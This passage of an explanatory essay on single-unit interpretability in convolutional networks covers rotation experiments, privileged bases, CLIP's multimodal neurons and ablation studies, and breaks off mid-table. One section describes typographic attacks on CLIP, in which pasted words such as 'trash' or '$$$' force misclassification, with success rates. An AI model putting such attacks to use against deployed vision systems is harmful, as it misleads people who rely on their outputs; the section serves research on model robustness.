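Rotating the layer does not have to change the network's answers. Call the layers up to conv5 f and the layers after it g, so that the network computes g(f(x)) for an image x. The rotated layer is r = Qf(x). The transpose of a rotation matrix, Q<sup>T</sup>, reverses the rotation, so a network whose later part computes g(Q<sup>T</sup>r) gives

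g(Q<sup>T</sup>Qf(x)) = g(f(x))

for every image. Two networks can therefore have identical accuracy and very different numbers of detectors.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use a rotated layer without someone inserting Q<sup>T</sup> by hand. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365, reset the three fully connected layers above them, and retrained them. The original accuracy was 50.3%. After retraining, it was 51.9% with the frozen layers' output unrotated and 51.7% with it rotated. The rotation barely changed accuracy, probably because the first retrained layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and can absorb Q<sup>T</sup> into its weights.

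So the later layers don't need concepts to be encoded by single units. The check doesn't show that a whole network could learn equally well with rotated axes, because the frozen layers had already been trained in the usual way.

### Why random directions can look meaningful

A layer with two units, one that responds to dogs and one that responds to cars, helps explain how Szegedy's team and Bau's could reach opposite conclusions. Rotating the layer's axes by 45 degrees gives two new directions, the difference and the sum of the units, each divided by √2.

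| Position shows | Dog unit | Car unit | (Dog − car) / √2 | (Dog + car) / √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| a car | 0 | 10 | −7.1 | 7.1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum responds to both dogs and cars, so its top images would look like a mixture. The difference still peaks on dogs, so someone who looked only at its top images would call it a dog detector, which would be accurate for the top of its range.

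A random direction in conv5 mixes 256 units instead of two. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is √(1/256) = 1/16, and the largest is usually only about 3/16. If a few of the most heavily weighted units are inactive on most images but respond strongly to some, those images can still make up most of the top of the ranking and share a theme.

Network Dissection requires more of a direction than a few good images, and most units are too weak to meet its cut-off once they are combined with many others. Suppose dogs cover 0.5% of all pixels, and a unit's activations are 1.7 standard deviations higher on dogs than elsewhere. If the activations follow a bell curve, the unit's mask contains about 17% of the dog pixels, for an IoU of about 0.095. Now suppose this unit has a weight of 1/16 in a direction, and the other units vary as much, independently, and carry no information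 about dogs. Dogs then raise the direction's value by only 1.7 / 16, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The mask contains 0.7% of the dog pixels, and the IoU drops to 0.003. With a weight of 3/16, the IoU would be 0.006, still far below the cut-off of 0.04.

Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best direction in a rotated layer. For most of the concepts, the unit had a higher IoU and its top images looked more consistent. For heads, the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's. Szegedy's method would have missed this difference because it judges a direction by its top images.

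The 80% figure could still exaggerate a modest loss, because it is based on counting detectors above a cut-off. If many units had an IoU of 0.05 and rotation lowered it to 0.035, all of them would disappear from the count. Network Dissection also ignores the low end of each direction, such as the difference's response to cars in the table.

Units also differ in how strongly they respond. A random rotation gives every unit the same typical weight, so units with large activations contribute most to nearly every direction. Many rotated directions could then match the same few concepts, which would lower the number of unique detectors even if the total number of detectors fell less. Rescaling every unit's activations to the same spread before rotating would test how much this matters. Differences in response strength seem unlikely to explain a loss of 80% in a layer where, as the dilution example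 shows, a typical detector can lose only a little of its signal before it stops counting as a detector.

### How ReLU singles out the unit axes

The second hypothesis can be true only if something makes the unit axes different from all other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a layer's axes a privileged basis if the network encourages features to align with them. It gives word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, as an example of a space without a privileged basis. The direction from "man" to "woman" may be meaningful in such a space, but there is no reason to expect the individual axes to be.

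*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) starts from the case of a two-layer network with no nonlinearity between the layers. If the layers have weight matrices W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub>, the network computes W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x. For any rotation matrix Q, replacing W<sub>1</sub> with QW<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> with W<sub>2</sub>Q<sup>T</sup> rotates the hidden activations without changing any output. The network therefore works equally well on any rotated set of axes, which means it has no privileged basis.

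A ReLU between the layers breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. In the dog and car layer, a car gives the activations (0, 10), which a ReLU doesn't change because neither is negative. But if we rotate the activations first, they become (−7.1, 7.1), and the ReLU changes them to (0, 7.1). Rotating back gives (5, 5), which means half dog and half car. A dog's activations come out of the same three steps unchanged, because both are positive after the first rotation.

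Moving a network's features to new axes therefore changes how the ReLU affects them. When a feature has its own unit, the bias and ReLU can remove weak responses to it without changing the other features. If a unit mixes two features, the ReLU applies a single threshold to their combined response.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) likewise traces the privileged basis to functions such as ReLU, and presents a tool for checking whether activations cluster around it after training. This check is useful because other pressures can outweigh the incentive to align with the basis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that features in a layer with a privileged basis often don't align with it. The rotation experiment is evidence that AlexNet's units are special, and ReLU offers a possible explanation.

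A theorem about unsupervised learning shows why some such asymmetry is necessary. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved that models cannot recover the independent factors behind a set of unlabeled images without built-in assumptions about the model or the data.

Suppose an object's size a and brightness b are independent and have bell-shaped distributions, with both measured in standard deviations. Then (a − b) / √2 and (a + b) / √2 are also independent and have the same distributions. A model that stores these mixtures can produce exactly the same images as one that stores size and brightness, so a learner could not determine which pair is the real one from any number of unlabelled images. The theorem extends this to independent factors with other distributions, using more complicated mixtures.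 Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that they could not reliably pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels.

AlexNet is trained with labels, so the theorem doesn't rule out what Bau and colleagues observed, but it does mean the alignment can't come from the statistics of images alone. ReLU, the class labels and the rest of the training procedure are all possible sources.

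### What batch normalization does to the axes

Batch normalization reduced both the number of unique detectors in AlexNet and the class selectivity of the networks that Morcos and colleagues trained. It did not reduce AlexNet's accuracy on Places205, which was 50.5% with batch normalization and 50.0% without it.

Zhou and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that batch normalization "whitens" a layer, which evens out differences in scale and lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. If the axes drift, concepts would be spread over many units, much as they are after a random rotation.

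There are reasons to doubt this. Strict whitening gives every unit the same variance and removes the correlations between units, so that no direction has more variance than another. Batch normalization rescales each unit separately but leaves the correlations in place, so it depends on the unit axes. The network also still has the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately too. ResNet and DenseNet, which had the most unique detectors in the comparison of architectures, both use batch normalization throughout. They differ from AlexNet in many other ways, but batch normalization evidently doesn't prevent a network from having many detectors. Selectivity could also fall without any rotation, if rescaling keeps units active on more images.

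One could test Zhou's explanation by applying a random rotation to the network with batch normalization. If its units are already as mixed as random directions, the number of detectors should hardly change. If the number drops sharply again, the units were still more interpretable than random directions, and batch normalization made them less selective in some other way.

### Do different networks find the same axes?

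The rotation experiment depends on a list of concepts, but researchers can avoid the list by training a network twice and comparing the units. If the axes were arbitrary, each run would produce its own random rotation of the same space. With 256 uncorrelated units of equal variance, a unit's correlation with its best match in the other network would then be about 3/16, or 0.19, which is the largest weight in a typical random direction. A much higher correlation would mean that the runs had found some of the same axes.

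*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared networks with AlexNet's architecture, trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights, by pairing units whose activations rose and fell together on the same images. Many units had a close counterpart in the other network, but some had none. In other cases, a small group of units in one network spanned the same subspace as a group in the other, though the individual units differed. Li and colleagues interpreted this as a mixture of a local code and a slightly distributed one. This is close to what we would expect from a sparse code, and hard to reconcile with a purely local or fully distributed one.

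Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found axes that were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They also report that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. Faces and food have no biological importance to a network, so biological importance can't be the only reason such axes arise.

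In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether the choice of axes affects performance. They trained 180 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, adding a term to the objective that pulled one layer towards the axes of a reference network or away from them. In every layer they tested, the networks pulled towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the idea that nonlinear functions such as ReLU make some axes more useful than others.

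The result is suggestive, but the two groups had tasks of unequal difficulty. A good classifier already somewhat resembles the reference, so pulling a network away from it interferes with learning to classify. The alignment score also depends on both the layer's axes and its overall geometry. The networks pulled away from the reference may have lost accuracy because their geometry got worse. A cleaner comparison would change only the axes and keep the geometry fixed.

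*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a more general reason for convergence, arguing that privileged axes emerge from the constraints of the task. A hard task has fewer good solutions than an easy one, so networks that solve the hard task are more likely to resemble each other.

The advantage of a network's own axes over random ones can vary considerably. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a similar rotation test on 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to the most correlated unit of another using one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on new ones. It averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the models' own axes did better in every pair. An optimised rotation gave a much higher correlation than the models' own axes. According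 to de Varda and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Khosla's group found that the axes of convolutional networks and of the brain's sensory areas are much closer to the best possible rotation.

The language models also complicate the explanation based on ReLU. The activations in this test come from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, and no function acts on the stream's units one at a time. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may be responsible, because the widely used method Adam scales each weight's update separately. Most of the effect seems to come from training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, the advantage of the models' own axes was about 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and about 0.014 after it.

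### What beating random directions proves

De Varda and colleagues distinguish the claim that an axis recurs in independently trained systems from the claim that it lines up with something people can name. The matching experiments support only the first claim, because two networks could share an axis that no word describes, such as one of the face axes that Chang and Tsao found in macaques. The conv5 rotation experiment supports the second claim for the concepts in Broden. It rules out the prediction of a fully distributed code that single units match concepts no better than random directions do.

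But the 80% loss is compatible with a layer full of polysemantic units, because a random direction in 256 dimensions is a weak baseline. Imagine a layer of 256 units in which each unit responds equally to two unrelated concepts and no two units share a concept, which makes 512 concepts in total. Each unit has a weight of 1/√2, or 0.71, on each of its two concepts. After a random rotation, a typical weight is 0.71 / 16, or 0.044. The units would therefore align with individual concepts far better than the random directions do, even though every unit responds to two concepts.

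Even if units are more interpretable than random directions, other directions may be more interpretable still. A random direction is unlikely to detect dogs well, so a direction fitted to pictures of dogs is a much stronger baseline for a dog-detecting unit. Testing whether the network relies on its interpretable units more than on other directions requires ablation.

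## How abstract are the concepts that single units respond to?

A unit for red and a unit for airplanes count equally in a tally of detectors. But red can be identified from a single pixel, whereas airplanes vary in shape, colour, angle and background. Here, one concept is more abstract than another if the images that show it have less in common as patterns of pixels. From least to most abstract, Broden's categories are roughly colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Ideas that a photograph, a drawing and a written word can all convey are more abstract still.

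### Concept types by layer

Zhou and colleagues sorted the interpretable units of an AlexNet trained on Places205 by the type of concept they matched.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

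Colour units make up 63% of the interpretable units in conv1 but only 6% in conv5, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. The number of object units increases most between conv2 and conv3, before the number of texture units peaks in conv4. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the later layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

Network Dissection labelled two units in conv1 as object detectors, but these labels are doubtful. Each unit computes one weighted sum over a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which is too little to recognise an object, and raters accepted neither label. The activations of a filter that detects only pale blue, for example, could overlap with the sky in many photographs.

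### How the training task shapes the list

Networks with the same architecture learn different kinds of concepts when trained on different tasks. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 self-supervised networks, which learn from targets that come with the images or videos, such as the order of video frames, instead of labels written by people. These networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. One that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame did have some object detectors, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps to predict sounds. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch to write captions had many object detectors. So object detectors don't require a fixed list of classes, and training on sentences that mention objects seems to be enough.

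A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. This seems to fit poorly with Bau and colleagues' hypothesis that units represent the concepts required for a network's task, since predicting colours arguably requires colour concepts more than most tasks do. However, the network's input contains no colour, so a unit could match "green" only by responding to things that are usually green, such as grass. The shortage of colour detectors may therefore reflect the network's input more than its task.

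### How units change their concepts

Object and part detectors appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps. Zhou and colleagues checked whether those in conv5 had started out as colour or texture detectors, and found no such pattern. Some units instead switched between things that appear together. Unit 74 detected roads before it detected cars, and unit 108 detected roads before airplanes, which often stand on runways. Others settled on a concept early. Unit 138, for example, had begun to detect snowy mountains by step 2,446, when the network had processed about 626,000 images.

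Units also change during fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues training on a new dataset. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on Places, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept. When they fine-tuned a Places network on ImageNet, 135 did. They sorted the 117 units that changed in the first experiment by what the old and new concepts had in common.

| What the two concepts shared | Units |
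|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

Two dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which suggests they had encoded something about animals in general. But a unit for white dogs came to detect waterfalls, after its best label had passed through "white" and "crystalline". Most of the changes were more like the waterfall case, since 96 of the 117 units kept a visual property and only 13 kept a type of object. A loose standard of similarity would produce many such matches, so it would help to know how often two randomly chosen concepts share a shape or texture. Still, if a unit can shift from dogs to waterfalls because both are white, the label "dog" probably made it sound more abstract than it was.

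### When an abstract label hides a simple cue

The same worry applies to the conv4 unit that Network Dissection labelled "crosswalk" and people described as "horizontal lines". Both labels fit a crosswalk seen from the kerb. But a unit that responds to horizontal lines should also respond to window blinds and staircases, while one that responds to crosswalks should still do so when the stripes run vertically in the image.

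The IoU is only a partial check. Responses to blinds lower the unit's score for "crosswalk", but the unit keeps that label as long as no other concept in Broden scores higher. People mislabel units too, as when they chose "windows" for the unit that Network Dissection labelled "chequered".

How much this matters depends on what the label is for. In photographs of streets, broad horizontal lines on the ground are good evidence of a crosswalk, so a network that classifies scenes may need nothing better. A researcher who wants to predict the unit's response to a staircase needs the simpler description, "horizontal lines." To find out whether the unit responds to the concept or the cue, researchers have to test it on images that contain only one of them.

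### Selective units in untrained networks

Networks with random weights strengthen the objection, because they can have selective units without having learned anything. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues tested an untrained AlexNet on grey images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 conv5 units per network responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. At the significance level they used, chance would produce at most about 43.

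However, they counted every position in every activation map as a separate unit, 43,264 in all. The 250 units therefore average about one of the 169 positions in each map, and no particular filter supplied most of them. A channel that detected faces should respond to a face at any position, so the result doesn't show that an untrained network has face units in the sense used here.

The face-selective positions responded less to scrambled faces, but the arrangement they depended on may still be simple. Baek and colleagues generated the patterns that these positions preferred and got rough face-like layouts. They also found that classes whose images produced more tightly clustered responses had more selective units (correlation 0.59). They concluded that objects with a simple configuration are most likely to get selective units without training.

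Selectivity in untrained networks also has limited uses. A classifier using only the responses at the face-selective positions could tell faces from the other objects nearly as well as one using the whole layer. But in *Challenging the Classical View*, a test of whether features from another untrained network could identify facial expressions from a new viewing angle gave an accuracy of about 16%, close to chance. Training Baek's networks on ImageNet made their face-selective positions less selective. Adding face images to the training set made them more selective than before training, though there were fewer of them.

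Number is a harder case because "three" describes three dots of any size in any arrangement. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, found units tuned to particular numbers of items in a network trained only to recognise objects. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, then reported such units in an AlexNet with randomly shuffled filter weights, tested on patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Shuffling destroys the learned filters but keeps the values of the trained weights, so this network was not entirely untrained. KAIST, the Korean institute where the team worked, presents the team's full 2021 paper, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, as evidence that innate abilities can arise from the statistical complexity of layered connections.

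According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, both teams traced number tuning to weighted sums of units whose activity rises or falls as the number grows. In an invented example, one input gives 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 for one to five dots, and another gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. A unit with a weight of −2 on each input and a bias of 4 then gives 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. It responds most to three dots without counting them, and its inputs might not measure number. If all the dots are the same size, total bright area rises with their number, so two inputs that measured area would give the same result.

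Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* that number usually varies together with area and density. Researchers therefore need patterns in which these properties vary separately, and Jang and colleagues used three sets of patterns for this kind of check. A unit that prefers three dots in every set shows a kind of abstraction that Network Dissection does not test for.

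A network that learns to use number may not rely on the number-sensitive units it had before training. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* describes a network in which some of these units kept their preferred number throughout number training. After training, the network reached 99.7% accuracy with those units disconnected from the output, but only 25% when they were the only units left connected.

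### Units for an idea in pictures and words

The most abstract units reported in convolutional networks come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. It learns from pictures and captions from the internet to give a picture and its own caption a higher score than mismatched pairs. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied versions whose image network is a ResNet. They concentrated on the roughly 2,560 units in the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized version.

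Goh and colleagues first looked at the dataset images that activated each unit most, and so found a unit in CLIP for Spider-Man. They also generated images to maximise a unit's activation, and tested which English words, drawn as pictures, activated it most. The Spider-Man unit, number 244, responds to photographs of spiders and of people in the costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". For comparison, they show a unit in GoogLeNet that detects people, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The CLIP unit is closer to the human cell that responded to Halle Berry's photograph, her portrait and her name.

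The team themselves classified an apparently random sample of 50 units from this layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable, with an error range of 64% to 88%, and another 18% to be polysemantic. These figures can't be compared with the counts for AlexNet, because outside raters checked the descriptions of AlexNet's units.

For a few units, Goh and colleagues measured responses over the whole range of activations. They collected a fixed number of images at each of several equal steps across the range and had a person sort them into categories without seeing the activations. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they used about 650 images, and more than 90% of those that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to him. This measures precision but can miss pictures of Trump that leave the unit inactive, so they also searched the web for photographs of 11 people speaking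 at a microphone. They used the same kind of scene for everyone, which makes it less likely that the unit was responding to microphones. Photographs of Trump activated it most, and those of his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly.

The same procedure gave more complicated results for an East Africa unit. Flags and country names activated it most strongly. But medium activations, which are far more common, mostly came from pictures of people and seemed to depend on their ethnicity. This fits La Rosa and colleagues' proposal that a unit recognises different concepts at different levels of activation.

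A single visual cue can't explain the Spider-Man unit, since a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider" have no obvious shape or colour in common. The unit might still combine several cues, one for legs and another for letters, without anything we would call understanding. Responses to text suggest that both spelling and meaning matter. A unit for positive feelings responds to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish, and to congratulations in Indonesian. But Goh and colleagues found no unit that responded to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script. A unit for angels also responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map.

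Training on captions probably explains why such units exist. A picture of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" are both likely to have captions that mention spiders, so the network benefits from giving them similar representations. Matching images to captions may not be essential, because an earlier version trained to generate text had similar units. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that a language model also has units that respond to the content of images, which extends the finding beyond convolutional networks.

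Few concepts have their own unit, though. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises by combinations of units, and Trump is the only person for whom the team found a unit in every version. Every version has a unit for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, adds that CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, although the team could not find a unit for the city.

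### What typographic errors show

Because CLIP's units respond to words as well as things, a written word can make the network misclassify a picture. Goh and colleagues pasted a word eight times onto each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the network changed its answer to the target class. The text altered 7% to 8% of the pixels. Without the text, the network classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

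| Text added | Class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The team searched for words that worked, so these success rates are not typical. They found three of the four attacks by looking for units sensitive to particular text. The piggy bank attack, for instance, came from a unit that responds to both piggy banks and words like "price" and "cheap".

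The errors suggest that "piggy bank" is the wrong name for what this unit encodes. OpenAI calls it a finance unit, which fits its responses better. Finance is a more abstract concept than piggy banks, but it is less useful for identifying what is in a photograph, since a price tag relates to money but isn't a piggy bank. The difference rarely matters for CLIP's usual task of matching images to captions, because a caption may mention a thing whether the picture shows the thing or its name, but ImageNet classification requires the network to distinguish the two.

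People have a milder form of this problem. In the Stroop test, they name the colour of the ink more slowly and less accurately when the letters spell a different colour. But a person who sees a picture of a dog with dollar signs across it can still report both the dog and the writing. CLIP can't take longer over the harder cases, and it made errors on a large share of them. The pasted text could mislead CLIP through many units at once, so the success rates don't measure how much the finance unit contributes. Switching off that unit and checking whether the network recognises the dog again would test this directly.

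## Does the network depend on its selective units?

Selectivity scores describe when a unit responds, but they can't show whether the network depends on that response. To test this, researchers ablate units in a trained network, which shows what that network uses, or train a network with a penalty on selective units, which shows whether a network needs them. The two results can differ because one network may rely heavily on selective units while another works without them.

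### Removing units one at a time

Morcos and colleagues ablated a unit by fixing its whole activation map at zero for every image, without retraining the network. They studied a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

The CIFAR-10 networks lost more accuracy when the team fixed units at their average activation instead of at zero. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for nine images out of ten and 10 for the tenth, so its average is 1. Fixing it at 0 changes its output only for the tenth image, while fixing it at 1 also sends a weak false signal for the other nine. But zero can do harm if a unit's output always lies between 4 and 6, because later layers never normally receive a zero from it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of methods for studying the inside of networks, warns that setting units to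 zero can cause artificial disruptions of this kind.

Morcos's team first compared networks that had learned general patterns with networks that had memorised their training images. They forced memorisation by shuffling some or all of the training labels. They then removed more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, because a network can't generalise from random labels. Accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The team's explanation is that a memorising network has more to store, so it uses more of its capacity and any given unit is more likely to matter.

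The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

The team removed units at random in these experiments, so the results don't show whether selective units matter more than others. To test that, they compared each unit's class selectivity index with how much the network's error on test images rose when that unit was removed. The rank correlation was 0.095 for the MNIST network. For the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying networks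 through their most selective units may be misleading.

### Small losses overall, large losses for some classes

Average accuracy over all classes can hide a large drop in one of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) therefore measured the effect of each ablation on every class separately. For example, unit 115 in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places365 responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

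Both results can be true because overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23 / 365, or 0.06 points, and the loss for bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04. Removing a unit also slightly raises accuracy in some classes, which offsets part of the loss.

Selective units look unimportant by any overall measure because accuracy is averaged over 365 classes. If removing a unit leaves the network unable to recognise one class but doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. Removing a unit that adds one point to every class lowers it by a full point. Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a conv5 unit was for a class, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt accuracy on the worst-affected class. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted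 both kinds of damage.

Averaging accuracy across classes explains less of what Morcos's team found on CIFAR-10. The dataset has only ten classes, so failing completely on one would lower overall accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, which would be hard to miss.

The team also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than these figures, because the team appears to have chosen the units and measured the drop on the same images.

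If highly selective units matter for particular classes, their selectivity scores should help predict which class each unit supports. The team trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets to predict which class ablating each unit would damage most, and tested it on two more AlexNets. It was right for 38.7% of units when it used their overlap with Broden's concepts, and for 38.1% when it used their class selectivity. The team counted this as a win for concepts, but the two test networks have 256 units each, so the difference is only three units out of 512 and the measures did about equally well. Both did far better than random guessing among 365 classes, which would be right 0.3% of the time.

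### How much of the largest loss could be noise?

The loss for the worst-hit class is the largest of 365 numbers, so chance can inflate it, as it can inflate the class selectivity index. Suppose removing a unit turns some right answers wrong and equally many wrong answers right, spread at random over the classes. The true loss is then zero for every class, but by chance some class will lose more right answers than it gains. The table shows roughly how large the biggest apparent loss among 365 classes would be. It covers both 200 test images per class, which Zhou and colleagues report for Places, and 100, which Bau and colleagues report for Places365.

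| Test images per class | 2% of answers change in each direction | 5% change in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 9 points |

Losses of 15 and 23 points are well beyond this, as is the 50-point loss for waterfalls when the team removed a unit that responds to them. The affected classes also make sense, which they wouldn't if the losses were due to chance. It is less certain that more than half of the units in conv5 each cause a loss of over 10 points for some class when removed, since noise could account for much of a loss that size. A simple remedy would be to find the class with the largest loss on half of the images and measure its loss on the other half.

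As another check, the team applied a random rotation like the one in Bau's conv5 experiment and removed one rotated direction at a time, leaving the rest of the layer intact. They recorded the largest class loss for each direction, as they had for each unit, so noise should inflate both figures. In AlexNet and in a ResNet-18, removing units caused larger losses for the worst-hit class than removing random directions. The two kinds of removal differed very little in their effect on overall accuracy.

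Part of the gap may arise because removing a very active unit takes away more than removing a random mixture of units. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that these networks concentrate information about particular classes more in individual units than in random mixtures of them.

### The twenty most important units for a class

Bau and colleagues used different images to choose units and to test them. In a VGG-16 trained on Places365, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class in the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on held-out images.

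In the main example, the class "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives balanced accuracy for telling ski resorts from all other scenes (chance is 50%) and ordinary accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%).

| Units removed | Ski resort | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
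| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy understates the damage. If the network almost never mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of the ski resorts. That share falls to 28% after the network loses four units and to 7% after it loses twenty.

Results for the other classes were similar. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, and removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. So each class depends mostly on about 4% of the layer's units. This is evidence for a sparse code rather than a fully distributed one, in which every class would depend a little on most units.

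However, the experiment doesn't show that the unit axes are special. A class could also depend mostly on a few directions in a rotated layer if researchers picked the most important ones. Ranking 512 random directions in the same way and removing the top 20 would test this. Bau's team also chose units by their effect on a class and looked up their labels afterwards, so the result doesn't show that every unit with a clear label is important.

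### Switching objects on and off in an image generator

Ablating units in a classifier can only change the label it outputs, but in a network that produces images, researchers can see a unit's effect in the image. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produced pictures of churches. A GAN learns to imitate a collection of photographs, then turns random numbers into realistic images. Its units act before the picture exists, so a tree unit can only help draw trees, not detect them.

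The team identified the 20 units in one layer that overlapped best with trees in the generated images and set their outputs to zero. Over 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The remaining trees suggest that other units also help produce them.

They also forced 20 door units to a high value at chosen places in the picture. Doors appeared on buildings, most easily where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. Doors almost never appeared in trees or the sky. So the units can prompt the network to draw a door, but whether one appears also depends on what the rest of the network is drawing there.

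*GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier paper on the same kind of network, points out that a unit can overlap with trees in the output without causing them. The paper therefore also chose sets of units by their average causal effect, which is how much the trees change when the units are switched on or off, and compared them with sets chosen by IoU.

### Why redundancy misleads

A network can perform just as well after one unit is ablated, even when it needs the information that unit carries. Suppose a later layer adds the outputs of two identical dog units that each output 1 for a dog, and the network answers "dog" if the sum exceeds 0.8. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 1, so the network still recognises every dog, but removing both leaves 0 and it recognises none. If the threshold were 1.5, removing either unit alone would be enough to stop the network recognising any dogs.

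| Points of accuracy lost for dogs | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unit 1 only | 0 | 100 |
| Remove unit 2 only | 0 | 100 |
| Remove both | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 50 | 50 |

The last row shows a measure from game theory that accounts for such interactions. It is the average improvement in the result when a unit is added, taken over every possible order of adding the units one at a time. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley method, which estimates this value for the units of a network. Both dog units get credit in both cases, but the value no longer shows whether one could replace the other.

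Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found strong redundancy in real networks. They ranked the units of a layer by how much information each carried about the class, then removed them cumulatively from the top or the bottom of the ranking. In the 500-unit last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, the network lost its ability to classify only after they had removed about the top 250 units. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Removing any single unit from such a layer would reveal little about what the network uses.

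Redundancy also affects comparisons between layers. Amjad and colleagues found that units in deeper layers were generally more selective, but that those layers were also more redundant, so each unit mattered less. Pooling units from all layers can therefore reverse the relationship between selectivity and importance that holds within each layer, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
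|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of three units | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
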